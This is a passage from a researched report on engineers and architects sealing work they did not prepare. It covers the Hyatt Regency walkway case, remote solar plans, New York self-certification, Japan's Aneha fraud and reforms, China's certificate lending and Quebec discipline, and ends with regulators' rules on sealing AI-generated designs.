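- Duncan later testified that he meant the fabricator to design it, but his drawings did not give the loads that would have made this clear.
- Duncan approved the change of rods by telephone and expected a written request, which never came.
- The fabricator was busy and passed the detailed shop drawings to an outside firm, which assumed that the engineers had already designed the connection.
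- A technician at Gillum's firm reviewed the shop drawings but made no calculations for the connection.

Gillum then sealed the documents, relying on his team. Hoke says the project's structural engineer spot-checked parts of the shop drawings. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) reports the court's view that Duncan never reviewed them, although the firm's policy required a detailed check of special connections. The investigators found that the shop drawings carried review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect.

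Missouri's licensing board began proceedings in 1984. After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found Gillum, Duncan and their firm grossly negligent, and all three lost their licences. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the discipline in *Duncan v. Missouri Board* (1988).

Gillum argued that engineers customarily leave steel connections to the fabricator, but the court answered that custom could not override Missouri's statute. He had sealed the structural drawings without qualification, which made him responsible for the whole engineering project, including the connections, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". His refusal to accept this responsibility was itself unprofessional conduct.

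Two other holdings matter for anyone who seals work in bulk. As Rechtien explains, the court said that an engineer owes more care when a faulty design could do more harm, so a brief review that might be excusable for a harmless detail can be gross negligence for a walkway over a crowd. It also said that a board, unlike someone suing for negligence, need not prove that the engineer's fault caused the harm. A board could therefore punish an engineer for failing to check a connection that has not failed.

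ASCE took a milder view of Gillum. Its conduct committee recommended expelling him, but its board of direction suspended his membership for three years instead. The board considered him "vicariously responsible" for the deaths, meaning answerable for a subordinate's fault, but not grossly negligent himself. The Missouri court blamed him for his own failure to make sure the drawings were sound before he sealed them.

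Gillum's own firm designed the hotel's structure, so this was not a case of plan stamping. It also doesn't prove that his workload caused the collapse. Gillum offered the workload as an excuse, and an engineer with ten projects might have trusted Duncan just as much. But an engineer with 60 or more projects has to decide which details deserve personal attention, and this one needed it because nobody had designed it before and nothing else would hold the walkway up if it failed.

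The case also shows why truss engineers write limits on their seal sheets. Gillum sealed without stating any limits and became responsible for everything. Florida's written requirements would have addressed the confusion in Kansas City more directly, because they require the engineer of record to specify what someone else must design. A delegated engineer would then have had to seal the connection calculations, and it would have been easy to notice that they were missing.

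### Solar panels on houses the engineer never visited

A truss plant makes a new product from known materials, but rooftop solar panels go on a house that may be decades old, and whoever plans the installation has to find out what supports the roof. In a common arrangement, the installer photographs the roof and attic, a design office draws the panel layout, attachments and wiring, and an engineer who may live in another state seals the plan set. The installer then files it with the building department.

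In *PE stamp fees* (Arias), an electrical engineer in New York asks an online forum what he should charge for stamping such plans. His company handles slightly more than 50 residential projects a month, or about 600 a year. If he did nothing else, he could spend three hours on each, including any written evaluations New York required.

The engineers who replied disagreed about whether he could do it. One said that none of the five states where he had held a licence allowed the sale of a stamp. Another thought that an engineer could seal anyone's drawing if he understood it. A third pointed to New York's rule, and a fourth liked the written evaluation because it could protect the engineer if something went wrong ten years later. The thread shows that practising engineers disagree about what the law is, though it isn't evidence of how most solar engineers behave.

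A Minnesota case shows how remote work on solar plans can go wrong. According to the *Stipulation and Consent Order* from the Minnesota Board of Architecture, Engineering, Land Surveying, Landscape Architecture, Geoscience and Interior Design, a contractor hired Manouchehr Hakhamaneshi, an engineer living in California, to plan solar panels for a Minnesota house in 2022. He worked from the contractor's photographs without visiting the house. In November the contractor started drilling into the roof, and the owner soon found wet insulation in the attic.

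The owner commissioned a report from a Minnesota engineer, who found several faults in the plans. The plans described the roof as trusses, but it had rafters made of two-by-fours. Nothing indicated that anyone had analysed whether the roof could carry the panels. The plans also left 18 inches clear for firefighters at the ridge, but the code required 36 inches on each side because the panels covered more than a third of the roof (704 of 1,099 square feet, or 64 percent).

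An engineer could have found the ridge error from the plans alone, because they gave both areas. To catch the mistake about the rafters, he needed a good photograph of the attic or someone on site who knew what to look for. Hakhamaneshi told the board that his office had checked that the photographs matched the drawings, then made the drawings and calculations and emailed them back "like we normally do for all of our projects".

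In 2024 he agreed to a $7,000 penalty, a reprimand and a stayed revocation, under which he would lose his licence only if California carried out its own stayed revocation. The board described the work as substandard but did not find that someone else had prepared the plans, so the case is evidence about working from photographs, not about plan stamping.

The California case against him is closer to plan stamping, though it had nothing to do with solar panels. In the *Accusation*, the executive officer of the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists alleged that a homeowner with a steep lot had hired an unlicensed designer through Upwork to design a workshop. The designer's company produced the plans, and the homeowner filed them in June 2020 with Hakhamaneshi's seal. Hakhamaneshi did not sign an agreement with the designer to be the company's "supervising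 engineer" until August. The city returned the plans twice with comments. The designer eventually quit and refunded $2,300. The homeowner then turned to Hakhamaneshi, and complained to the board when he did not help.

Hakhamaneshi faced charges of incompetence, which included inadequate supervision of the designer, and of aiding unlicensed practice. He gave up his right to contest them in a settlement with the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (*Decision*, 2024). The board put him on probation for 35 months and charged him $7,500 in costs.

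Neither board reported how many plans he sealed in a year. Both homeowners had obvious reasons to complain, since one had a wet attic and the other had a stalled permit. If a solar plan set misdescribed a roof's rafters but the roof was strong enough to carry the panels anyway, the plans would probably never reach a board.

### Self-certified buildings in New York City

New York City has let licensed architects and engineers certify their own plans since 1995. The Department of Buildings accepts the designer's statement that a project complies with the code and issues a permit without its usual full review. This saves the designer weeks of waiting and frees the city's reviewers for other work. The city then relies on the professional who seals the plans for checking that a plans reviewer would normally share.

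The city has relied on audits to keep designers honest, and for much of the programme's history it examined roughly one filing in five. This is a far stronger check than waiting for complaints. If the city picks filings at random, an architect who self-certifies ten projects a year has an 89 percent chance of at least one audit, and one who self-certifies 30 has a 99.9 percent chance. The busiest plan stampers in the earlier example could still expect to profit, but random audits reach the busiest filers first.

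However, an audit only compares the plans with the code, so, like Florida's probation reviews, it would miss an architect who sealed a competent drafter's work without supervising it.

The city's best-known offender, the Brooklyn architect Robert Scarano, filed his own designs, so he was not a plan stamper either. In 2006 the city accused him of misusing self-certification on buildings larger than the zoning allowed, and he gave up the privilege. Under self-certification, the city had relied on the person with the most to gain from a generous reading of the zoning rules to confirm that the plans complied. In 2010, after an administrative judge found that he had made false statements in his filings, the city barred him from filing any plans.

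The remedy may be more useful than the case itself. A city cannot revoke a state licence, but it can refuse to accept an architect's filings, which removes most of the seal's value there. Unlike a licensing board, a city also sees every plan set filed with it.

Ellis (2025), in *Engineering Ethics in Practice*, reviewed New York State's disciplinary actions against engineers from 2016 to 2025 and describes careless certification to New York City's Department of Buildings, including plans that failed audits, as one of the most common problems. His table only partly supports this. It lists 23 of 144 violations under professional negligence, which includes filing errors and failure to review plans, and six under dishonesty. Another 74 fall under "unprofessional practice", a mixed category that includes fee splitting and missed courses.

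In a 2024 case, an engineer had filed 31 TR-1 forms containing materially false statements. Engineers use these forms to take responsibility for special inspections during construction and to certify the results. According to Ellis, the engineer served six months of a two-year suspension, followed by two years' probation, and paid a $2,500 fine. The suspension, which probably hurt more than the fine, was harsher than any penalty in the plan-stamping orders from Wisconsin, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Arkansas. This suggests that boards impose harsher penalties for larger numbers of violations when they can count them.

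Engineers on the Texas coast certify buildings in a similar way. An owner there generally needs a certificate of compliance with windstorm standards to buy coverage from the state's insurer of last resort, and a licensed engineer can inspect the building and vouch that it meets them. As with the TR-1 forms, the main thing to check is whether the engineer or someone under her supervision inspected the building in person.

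### What made bulk sealing safer

The number of designs each engineer sealed does not explain which of these arrangements went wrong. A truss engineer may seal more designs in a day than Gillum had under way at one time, but it was Gillum's seal that was on a design whose failure killed more than 100 people.

| Setting | Who produces the design | What the sealer checks | Volume per seal | How it fails |
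|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof trusses | A technician and the plate company's software | One truss under the listed loads | Perhaps 300 to 500 a day | Wrong loads or layout |
| Hyatt Regency | An engineer's firm and a fabricator | The whole structure, mostly through subordinates | 60 to 70 projects at once | Nobody calculated a new connection |
| Solar plan sets | An installer and a design office | An existing roof, often from photographs | About 600 a year at one New York firm | Wrong facts about the house |
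| New York self-certification | The architect or engineer who certifies it | Compliance with the whole code | Varies by designer | False or careless statements |

Repetition helps when the designs really are alike. An engineer who has tested a truss program against thousands of roofs knows a lot about the next ordinary roof. Gillum's projects were separate buildings, and he learned little from one connection about a different connection elsewhere. Solar plan sets repeat the same panels and brackets, but the risk is in the roof underneath, which differs from house to house.

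The truss arrangement also works better when someone who knows the building checks what the technician typed. Maxfield did that in Maxfield's case, but on a house with no engineer of record, there may be nobody to do it. Even if only one truss design in 500 had a dangerously wrong load, an engineer who sealed 70,000 designs a year would seal 140 dangerous ones. A software fault could be worse because it might affect all 70,000 at once, but that would also make someone more likely to discover it.

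It is hard to say how well truss sealing has worked. Neither MiTek nor Maxfield gives a failure rate, and a truss designed for the wrong snow load may stand for 30 years because heavy snow never comes. The engineer could learn more from audits like New York's. Suppose each house needs 20 different truss designs, so that her 70,000 designs go into 3,500 houses. She could pick one house in every hundred at random and spend four hours comparing its truss loads and layout with the building plans. That would take 140 hours a year, about 8 percent of her working time, and would give her an estimate of how many of the designs she sealed were based on wrong information.

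## Lending one's name in Japan, China and Quebec

Plan stamping has local names outside the United States. Japan's law on architects forbids name lending, in which a licensed architect lets someone else work under the architect's name and title. In China, professionals "hang" a certificate (*guazheng*) by registering it with a firm where they don't work. Quebec has the *signature de complaisance*, a signature given as a favour on work that the signer neither did nor supervised. The three practices overlap, but a Chinese engineer who hangs a certificate may never see a drawing, because the firm may only want to look properly staffed.

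Japan and China have also gone further than American boards, which mostly wait for complaints. Japan began requiring a second structural review of larger buildings, and China compared professionals' registrations with their social insurance records.

### The Aneha case

On November 17, 2005, Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) announced that a hotel and 20 condominium buildings in and around Tokyo might be too weak to survive a major earthquake. Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect who specialised in structural design, had falsified the calculations. The known total soon reached 98 buildings in 18 prefectures, according to The Japan Times Weekly (2006). *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that engineers re-examined 14 of the buildings first and the authorities ordered 13 of them demolished.

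Aneha falsified his own calculations, so most of the case was not plan stamping. But the falsified designs got through because other people approved structural work they had not properly checked. Architecture firms outsourced their buildings' calculations to specialists like him. Only one first-class architect (the highest grade of licence) had to stamp the permit application as the person responsible, according to Nagahama (2008), an economist at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute. That architect might know little about structures. MLIT (2008) later reviewed the case and listed problems including lead architects who lacked the necessary ability, layers of subcontracting, and an unclear division of responsibility between specialists.

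The application then went to a local government or, since a 1998 change in the law, to a private inspection agency. "The selling point of private agencies is speed," a construction official said in The Japan Times' *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation*. Local governments and private agencies both missed the fraud. MLIT acknowledged that some falsifications were hard to detect in a quick review.

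Togo Fujita, the president of the inspection agency eHomes, was the first person to report Aneha to the ministry. Police later arrested both men and six others, according to The Japan Times Weekly. The police also suspected Aneha of letting Mikio Akiba, a structural designer, use his name and title as a first-class architect, which is the part of the case closest to plan stamping.

The courts convicted Aneha of falsifying data for six buildings and lying to a parliamentary committee, and sentenced him to five years in prison (The Japan Times Weekly, *Aneha's five-year sentence confirmed*, 2008). The building and architects' laws he was suspected of breaking carried only fines, of less than ¥500,000 and ¥300,000, so the prison term was presumably for the false testimony.

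The government then checked whether other designers had done the same. Experts compared calculations with drawings and redid the calculations for 103 buildings that private agencies had approved and 389 condominiums and other buildings nationwide. About 1 percent were not earthquake resistant, according to *Compliance with building standards (technical assistance in responding to noncompliance cases)* by NILIM, the national research institute that helped with the survey. About 24 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second were strong enough but had calculation errors.

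Most of the errors occurred because designers' models did not match the real building. The survey covered buildings with relatively demanding designs, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary ones. Honest mistakes appear to have been much more common than dangerous fraud, and they had passed the normal permit check. The government has continued to recalculate a sample of designs periodically, which can reveal errors that nobody has complained about.

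### The rules of June 2007

Japan's new rules took effect on June 20, 2007. If a building needed advanced structural calculations, a separate body now had to review them in addition to the ordinary permit check. The JSCA (2008), an association of structural engineers, described the original aim as having people of equal ability judge whether the designer's decisions were sound. That aim is much closer to the independent recalculation discussed earlier than to reading a finished plan.

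The reform also banned name lending and increased penalties. Permit applications had to name every architect who had worked on the design. Architects' offices had to report their work and staff to the prefectural governor each year. The public could inspect these reports and compare how much an office produced with how many architects it employed.

Japan treats name lending as fairly serious but less serious than dangerous design. On Tochigi Prefecture's disciplinary scale of 1 to 16, the entry covering name lending ranks 6, while designs that break technical standards and could cause a collapse or injuries rank between 9 and 15. Missing a compulsory course ranks 1, so the scale distinguishes name lending from missed training more clearly than Oklahoma's fines do.

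### The fall in permits and housing starts

Construction slowed almost immediately. The table combines MLIT's housing figures with monthly permit statistics from MLIT (2008). "Larger buildings" are those above a certain size, plus certain special types. The permit and housing columns cover buildings of every size.

| Month | Applications for larger buildings | Second reviews requested | Second reviews passed | All permits issued | Housing starts |
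|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 22,001 | – | – | 57,374 | 97,076 |
| June 2007 | 18,046 | 1 | 0 | 58,414 | 121,149 |
| July 2007 | 7,546 | 66 | 1 | 36,552 | 81,714 |
| August 2007 | 12,165 | 390 | 52 | 46,359 | 63,076 |
| September 2007 | 12,648 | 830 | 208 | 42,414 | 63,018 |
| October 2007 | 16,679 | 1,728 | 873 | 53,218 | 76,920 |
| December 2007 | 15,725 | 1,853 | 1,686 | 49,320 | 87,214 |
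| March 2008 | 15,234 | 2,007 | 2,058 | 49,374 | 83,991 |
| June 2008 | 16,568 | 2,202 | 2,260 | 53,696 | 100,929 |
| October 2008 | 15,291 | 1,960 | 2,167 | 50,996 | 92,123 |

In September 2007, housing starts were 44 percent lower than a year earlier, with flats and terraced housing down 59 percent and detached houses down 21 percent. The government cut its growth forecast for the fiscal year from 2.1 to 1.3 percent and blamed the stricter permit rules, according to The Japan Times' *Growth in '07 not going to top 1.3%* (2007). People called the downturn a "government-made recession". In a commentary on the ESP Forecast, a monthly survey of forecasters, the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute (2007) also attributed the fall in housing to the permit bottleneck, not weak demand.

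The worst of the slump lasted about six months. By January 2008, housing starts were only 6 percent below the previous year. A full recovery is harder to date, because the global recession arrived before starts had returned to their old level. In October 2008, they were still 16 percent below the October average for the five years before the reform. MLIT (2009) reports 1,039,214 starts for fiscal 2008, only 0.3 percent more than in fiscal 2007 and about 19 percent less than in fiscal 2006. By then the reform was no longer the only influence on starts. According to Aichi Prefecture, construction of flats had begun to rebound from the delays, while the recession was reducing demand for detached houses.

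### Whether Japan ran out of reviewers

A shortage of second reviewers can't explain most of the fall in July 2007, because the reviewers received only 66 requests that month. Designers had largely stopped filing, and applications for larger buildings were 62 percent lower than a year earlier. Even applications for small buildings such as two-storey wooden houses, which the second review did not cover, fell by 30 percent.

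Some designers had filed early to avoid the new rules, but this explains only a little of the drop. Applications for larger buildings were about 1,500 above the previous year's level in May and about 12,500 below it in July.

Late guidance probably mattered more. The ministry issued technical advice on the new structural rules on June 20, the day they took effect, and partly revised it on August 10, according to NILIM's list of related documents. Sumi (2007), in *Revised Building Standard Law and the Present Conditions of the Correspondence*, argued that the technical requirements had not essentially changed and blamed the confusion on poor publicity. The JSCA said that the ministry had revised the standards too quickly and that many problems became apparent only in use.

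Another obstacle was that the ministry had to recertify designers' structural calculation programs under a new system meant to prevent falsification. A designer whose usual program was still awaiting approval had a reason to postpone an application. The monthly figures do not separate delays caused by software from those caused by guidance.

The second review became a bottleneck in August. By the end of September, designers had requested 1,287 reviews and reviewers had passed 261. Monthly passes rose from 208 in September to 1,830 in February, too quickly for newly trained structural engineers to explain the increase. The new system may have recruited more experienced reviewers, but much of the early delay probably came from reviewers and designers learning the procedure. Even after a year, the JSCA complained that some reviewers misunderstood the law's purpose and demanded excessive checks.

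Hirano (2008), who ran a housing research firm, saw the second review's effect in the annual figures. Starts of mid-rise and high-rise housing fell by about 35 percent in fiscal 2007, compared with about 10 percent for low-rise housing. The difference is consistent with a shortage of reviewers but doesn't prove one, because larger buildings also depended more on the revised calculation rules and the software.

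The next stage of the reform provides better evidence of limited capacity. From May 2009, an architect with a new structural qualification had to check every building that required advanced calculations, including concrete buildings over 20 metres tall and steel buildings of four storeys or more. Candidates generally needed at least five years of structural design experience as first-class architects. Of the 12,044 people who took the first qualifying course, 5,983 had passed by December 2008 and another 3,889 were waiting for resit results.

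Japan had about 320,000 first-class architects in 2005, though Nagahama reports an estimate that only 30 to 40 percent were practising. Under the old system, any of them could stamp the application as the person responsible. Six months before the new requirement began, fewer than 6,000 had proved they could check an advanced structural design.

Even so, 5,983 people might have been enough nationwide. MLIT expected 25,000 to 30,000 buildings a year to need the check, or four or five for each qualified architect. But the architects were not spread evenly, and a small firm far from a big city might not know one. MLIT planned support centres in every prefecture to introduce firms to specialists.

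### The same problem in 2025

In its 2008 review, the ministry also noted that officials did not check the structure of small wooden houses if an architect had designed them. Some of those houses had turned out to violate structural rules. The exemption was a form of self-certification, as in New York. The ministry planned to reconsider it after training designers, but Japan did not narrow it until April 2025.

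Permits slowed again. MLIT interviewed 15 private inspection agencies and reported that the average time from preliminary review to permit, which had been three to seven days before the change, was about 29 days at the end of June and 39 days at the end of September. The agencies mentioned inexperienced designers, more structural calculations to check and too few licensed reviewers. MLIT proposed using AI to check applications before they reached the reviewers.

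Housing starts fell to an annual rate of 529,000 in May 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1969. Many builders had started work in March to beat the deadline, which weakens the drop as evidence of a reviewer shortage. Shinke (2025), another economist at Dai-ichi Life, considered that rush the main cause of the swing. The longer permit times are better evidence, and they suggest that earlier permits had been quick partly because nobody was checking the structure.

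### China's search for hung certificates

Chinese construction companies generally need a certain number of registered professionals to qualify for work. A company that is short of them can pay an engineer to register with it while she keeps working elsewhere. She earns extra money and the company appears to have enough staff, so neither has a reason to complain.

In late 2018 seven national agencies in China began a campaign against the lending of professional certificates. The notice from the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development (2018) covered architects, design engineers, construction managers, supervising engineers and cost engineers. It targeted people registered with a firm where they did not actually work, anyone who bought, sold or rented certificates, and recruitment agencies that arranged the deals. Offenders had until the end of January 2019 to cancel improper registrations,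 and authorities could excuse those who did.

Suppose an engineer works for a design institute in Chengdu but has registered her certificate with a builder in Guangzhou. The institute pays her social insurance contributions, so the insurance records list the institute, while the professional register lists the builder. An official can find the mismatch by comparing the two, without reading a drawing, interviewing her or waiting for a building to fail.

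Guangdong received data on registered professionals from a national platform and sent it to its cities, according to the Guangdong Department of Housing and Urban-Rural Development (2019). City officials had to verify each case in which a professional's insurance payer differed from their registered firm. The province extended the deadline for voluntary correction to the end of March and scheduled full checks from April to August, with monthly reports on the violations found.

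Some people with a mismatch really did work at their registered firm, and the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development (2019) exempted six groups of them in a supplementary notice, including retired people and university teachers employed by their university's design firm. Everyone else with a mismatch had to correct it, or explain the delay in writing and promise a date for correcting it. Officials would treat anyone who had not fixed the mismatch by the deadline as having hung their certificate.

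The number of certificates the campaign affected is unclear. The two national notices and Guangdong's instructions all came out before the full checks ended, so they give no final count. Counting penalties alone would understate the effect, because the campaign encouraged offenders to cancel their registrations quietly. A fall in registrations during the correction period would be a better measure, although some people would have left the register for ordinary reasons.

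Comparing records can find offenders whom complaints miss, but it can't detect what the records don't show. A company could defeat the check by paying insurance contributions for an engineer who never comes to work. A genuine employee could also pass it while sealing every drawing without reading it. North Carolina's old employees-only rule had a similar weakness.

### Favour signatures in Quebec

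In Quebec, each profession has an order that regulates its members. An official called a syndic investigates complaints, and a disciplinary council decides the case. The council can temporarily strike a member off the register, which works like a suspension.

One decision concerned an engineer whose main business was issuing safety attestations for excavations. He admitted that he was unfamiliar with the construction safety code and had explained only verbally how to remove a protective system. The council found that he had shown "complaisance" and carelessness in producing an official document about people's safety. It suspended him for two concurrent periods of five months and ordered him to pay $2,425 in costs, according to the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2017). The case involved an attestation rather than a set of plans, but the council was particularly concerned that he did this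 work routinely, and this counted against him.

A suspension like this can cost an engineer much more than the fines in the American orders. The plan stamper in the earlier example earned $100,000 a year from her seals, so a five-month suspension would cost her about $42,000, plus her income from legitimate engineering work during that time.

A case from Quebec's separate order for forest engineers is closer to plan stamping. A forest engineer signed forestry prescriptions and reports on completed work that a technician had prepared, without taking responsibility for the work or personally supervising it. Some of the prescriptions supported applications for financial aid and carried forged signatures of landowners who knew nothing about them. The council suspended the engineer, according to the Ordre des ingénieurs forestiers du Québec (2026). It considered his breach of an undertaking to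 the syndic's office a further reason for suspension, so the penalty was not for the unsupervised signatures alone.

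## Whether the law treats an AI system as a tool or as a subordinate

If an engineer uses AI to generate a house's structural drawings, whether she can seal them as her own work or would be stamping someone else's depends partly on whether the law treats the AI system as a tool or as a subordinate.

If the AI system is a tool, like a calculator, the engineer prepared the drawings herself, and a board would mainly ask whether the drawings are competent. If it is more like a junior engineer, she must supervise it while it works and know what it can do. If it is more like a drafter who sells house plans by mail, she is reviewing an outsider's finished design. Florida's successor rule would not help her in that case, because no engineer has sealed the earlier version. Utah's review procedure depends on whether the plans' author was licensed or exempt from licensing, and a computer program is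 neither.

In New York, an engineer who calls the AI system her tool could argue that she prepared the documents herself and therefore need not write an evaluation recording her review.

Florida's rule 61G15-30.008, *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), makes engineers responsible for the results of any software or hardware they use in providing engineering services. The rule is binding, and its wording is broad enough to cover AI.

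But being responsible for a result is different from having been in responsible charge of the work. A plan stamper is also responsible for the plans he seals, but that is no defence to a charge of plan stamping. Monica Gilmore, the executive director of Mississippi's engineering board, raised a similar doubt in NCEES's newsletter in April 2026. She wrote that engineers will answer for whatever they seal, whether or not they used AI, and asked whether that was enough.

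The tool label fits older software because the engineer still makes the decisions. She enters a span, a load and a grade of timber, the program calculates the stresses, and she picks a beam. An AI system that designs a whole house may choose where the posts go and whether the beam is timber or steel, and may assume a soil strength. Florida requires the engineer of record to make decisions like these if they could endanger the public.

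### What regulators have said

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors approved its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) on November 14, 2024, after Texas engineers had sent it numerous questions about AI. The board called AI software a tool that engineers may use if they review its outputs for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles. It said engineers should not use AI on projects they are not competent to do.

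The document's legal force is unclear because it begins as an approved advisory opinion but ends with a statement that the board will develop no new opinion, since existing law is adequate. Engineers should probably treat it as guidance on rules that already bind them. The board also defined AI software as a program capable of tasks such as "learning, decision making, and problem solving", which is an odd description of a tool in a profession where responsible charge depends on who makes the decisions.

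Architects' regulators took a similar position. In June 2024, 150 licensing board members attended a workshop on AI, and NCARB's directors later adopted a statement, published in Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*. The directors described AI as a source of labour-saving tools but acknowledged "legitimate questions" about how it might change the architect's responsibility.

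North Carolina asks for more in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which the state's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved on July 16, 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain the state's binding rule on responsible charge, so an engineer who ignores them risks breaking that rule. The engineer must exercise direct control, oversee all input data, and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". She should also review work in progress, use only data that a licensee has verified, and keep records of inputs, outputs and checks. These duties apply whether AI assists with the work or produces the final product. They are close to what the state expects of an engineer who supervises people.

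At its 2025 annual meeting, NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10, which describes AI as a tool to assist professional judgement. The statement accompanies a letter to licensees, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, engineers should oversee and validate "all critical processes", check results independently before anyone uses them, and document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind them. An engineer can record the loads she entered, but she usually cannot find out which drawings a model was trained on.

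The position statement is not binding, but it urges boards to write their own guidelines or rules. Idaho's board sent it to licensees on January 23, 2026, for their "awareness and consideration" and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The board also reported a noticeable national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses but gave no figures.

Raybon (2025), in *From the Executive Director*, a column in the October newsletter of Florida's board, asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm produces. Raybon answered that AI cannot replace the judgement or accountability of the engineer in responsible charge, which leaves open whether such a review is possible in practice. In the same issue, the board's chair, Denise Ramsey, invited engineers to suggest professional standards to add to the rules.

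Mississippi's architects' board has gone further by adopting a binding rule. Since June 8, 2026, architects there may not delegate critical decision-making to "automated systems, technological tools, or artificial intelligence", according to the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Rules* (2026). The ban covers tools, so it matters less whether the law treats an AI system as a tool or as a subordinate. The rule doesn't mention human assistants, so an architect may have more freedom to delegate to a junior colleague than to an AI system.

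Much will depend on what counts as a critical decision, which the board's summary does not define. A program that picks the cheapest of three beams an architect has approved probably isn't making one, but a program that decides how the house will resist wind probably is.

NCEES's members met again on August 18–21, 2026. None of the motion titles in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) mentions AI. The law enforcement committee had planned a webinar on AI for June, but it recommended no change to the model rule on seals until someone settles on better protection against forgery. According to NCEES's list of motions, another committee proposed defining a seal as a sign that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". This definition borrows the architects' term and might eventually affect AI-generated work, but a vote in favour would only have sent the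 wording to a further committee for drafting.

The table compares the duties of engineers and architects in the main statements. A dash means that the wording described above sets no such duty.

| Statement | Legal force | Part in making the design | Check on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1993 | Binding rule | – | – |
| Texas, 2024 | Guidance on existing rules | – | Review for completeness and accuracy |
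| North Carolina, 2025 | Guidelines on a binding rule | Control inputs, review work in progress | Be able to reproduce it without AI |
| NCEES statement 6.10, 2025 | Position statement | Oversee critical processes | Independent checks |
| Mississippi architects, 2026 | Binding rule | Keep critical decisions | – |

### The NSPE ethics opinion

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which cannot discipline anyone, applied the idea of responsible charge to an engineer's use of AI in case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In the case, a client hires an environmental engineer to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer's mentor, who used to review the drafts, has retired. The engineer drafts the report with AI software and produces the plans with an AI drafting tool, new to the market, that the engineer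 has never used.

The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, and then seals it as a draft. The engineer reviews the plans cursorily and makes a few adjustments for the site. The client is satisfied with the report apart from minor edits, though it reads as if two people wrote it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

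The panel found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had reviewed the text carefully enough to keep it under "direction and control", but had uploaded the client's information without permission and omitted technical citations. The panel did not consider using AI for the plans unethical in itself, but faulted the engineer for failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans. It also said the engineer did not have to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, although it favoured disclosure when AI plays a large part.

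The panel asked whether AI is a new tool or "something more", and its reasoning supports both answers. It compared AI with other design software when discussing disclosure, and with an engineering intern when discussing supervision. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints at the start, then question the AI's recommendations and understand the results before accepting them.

The panel also drew on two of its older cases. In case 90-6 it had allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design software, but warned that they might use it as a crutch. In case 98-3, an advertisement for a CD-ROM promised to make designing any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, even for an engineer who had never designed a highway. The panel found it unethical for an engineer to use the disc to offer services in a field where he had no experience.

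The panel's finding on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's strict position on after-the-fact review, which the panel quoted when it criticised the plans. The engineer produced both documents in much the same way, by entering the client's information and reviewing the output. The main difference was how well the engineer checked them. The panel therefore seems to have accepted careful review of AI-generated text as direction and control. It could have defended this by arguing that a report on a familiar subject may be easier to check than a set of plans, but it did not give that reason.

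### No disciplinary orders yet

No licensing board appears to have published an order punishing an engineer for sealing AI-generated work. The absence of such orders is weak evidence that engineers are using AI properly, because orders are rare and, as in Butler's case, can take years. In the year to June 2025, Florida's board renewed 41,603 licences and processed 192 complaints about engineering practice, but issued only 17 final orders, according to the newsletter that carried Raybon's column.

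A board could also discipline an engineer for a design without realising that AI generated it. If the plans lack safety features, the board can charge the engineer with negligence and never ask about AI.

Some state laws now confine licensing boards to the complainant's specific allegations, even when an investigation raises other concerns, as Clinton Campbell explained in NCEES's newsletter. If a homeowner complained only about an undersized beam, such a board might be unable to act on evidence that the engineer had never read the calculations.

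In a June 2026 article for NCEES's newsletter, Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, proposed that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool and whether the engineer used it correctly, with professional oversight and full responsibility for the output. She summarizes her view as "supervise your intern, monitor your AI", but does not explain how monitoring differs from supervising, which an engineer facing discipline would need to know.

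### Testing a house designed from a short prompt

Suppose an engineer gives an AI system the floor plan and address of the two-storey house with a bedroom over the garage. She specifies a snow load of 30 pounds per square foot and a 16-foot garage door, and asks for structural drawings. Twenty minutes later she has a full set with calculations. The design uses a laminated timber beam, assumes that the soil can bear 1,500 pounds per square foot, and braces the front wall with narrow panels beside the garage door. She reads the sheets for half an hour and seals them.

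The engineer chose the snow load, but the beam material, the soil strength and the bracing came from the system. Under Florida law, she should have considered the alternatives and made or approved each decision that affects safety. If the output did not include steel and she never thought of it, she did not consider the alternatives. She could have asked for three beam designs with their costs and chosen one, or looked up the soil conditions and supplied them herself.

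She also had no part in the design during the 20 minutes it took to generate, and North Carolina requires an engineer to be able to change or reject the work throughout its development. But she can easily treat the first output as a draft. She might correct the soil strength, enlarge a footing, reject the bracing and generate the drawings again. After several such rounds, it would be hard to say that she first saw the design when it was finished. Nobody loses a finished product if she starts again, whereas the buyer of mail-order plans has already paid a drafter for them.

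Florida might then ask her to explain why she used timber. She could ask the AI system and get a sensible answer about cost and headroom, but that answer might not describe how the system arrived at the beam. This matters less if she checks the price of steel and adopts the reasons as her own. If she only memorises the system's answer before her interview, she is like the flat-fee engineer who reads the drawings the night before.

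Her saved prompts would be better evidence than the interview. They could show when she received each version and what she changed, which is more than an investigator can usually learn about telephone calls with a drafter. North Carolina's guidelines already tell engineers to keep their inputs and outputs.

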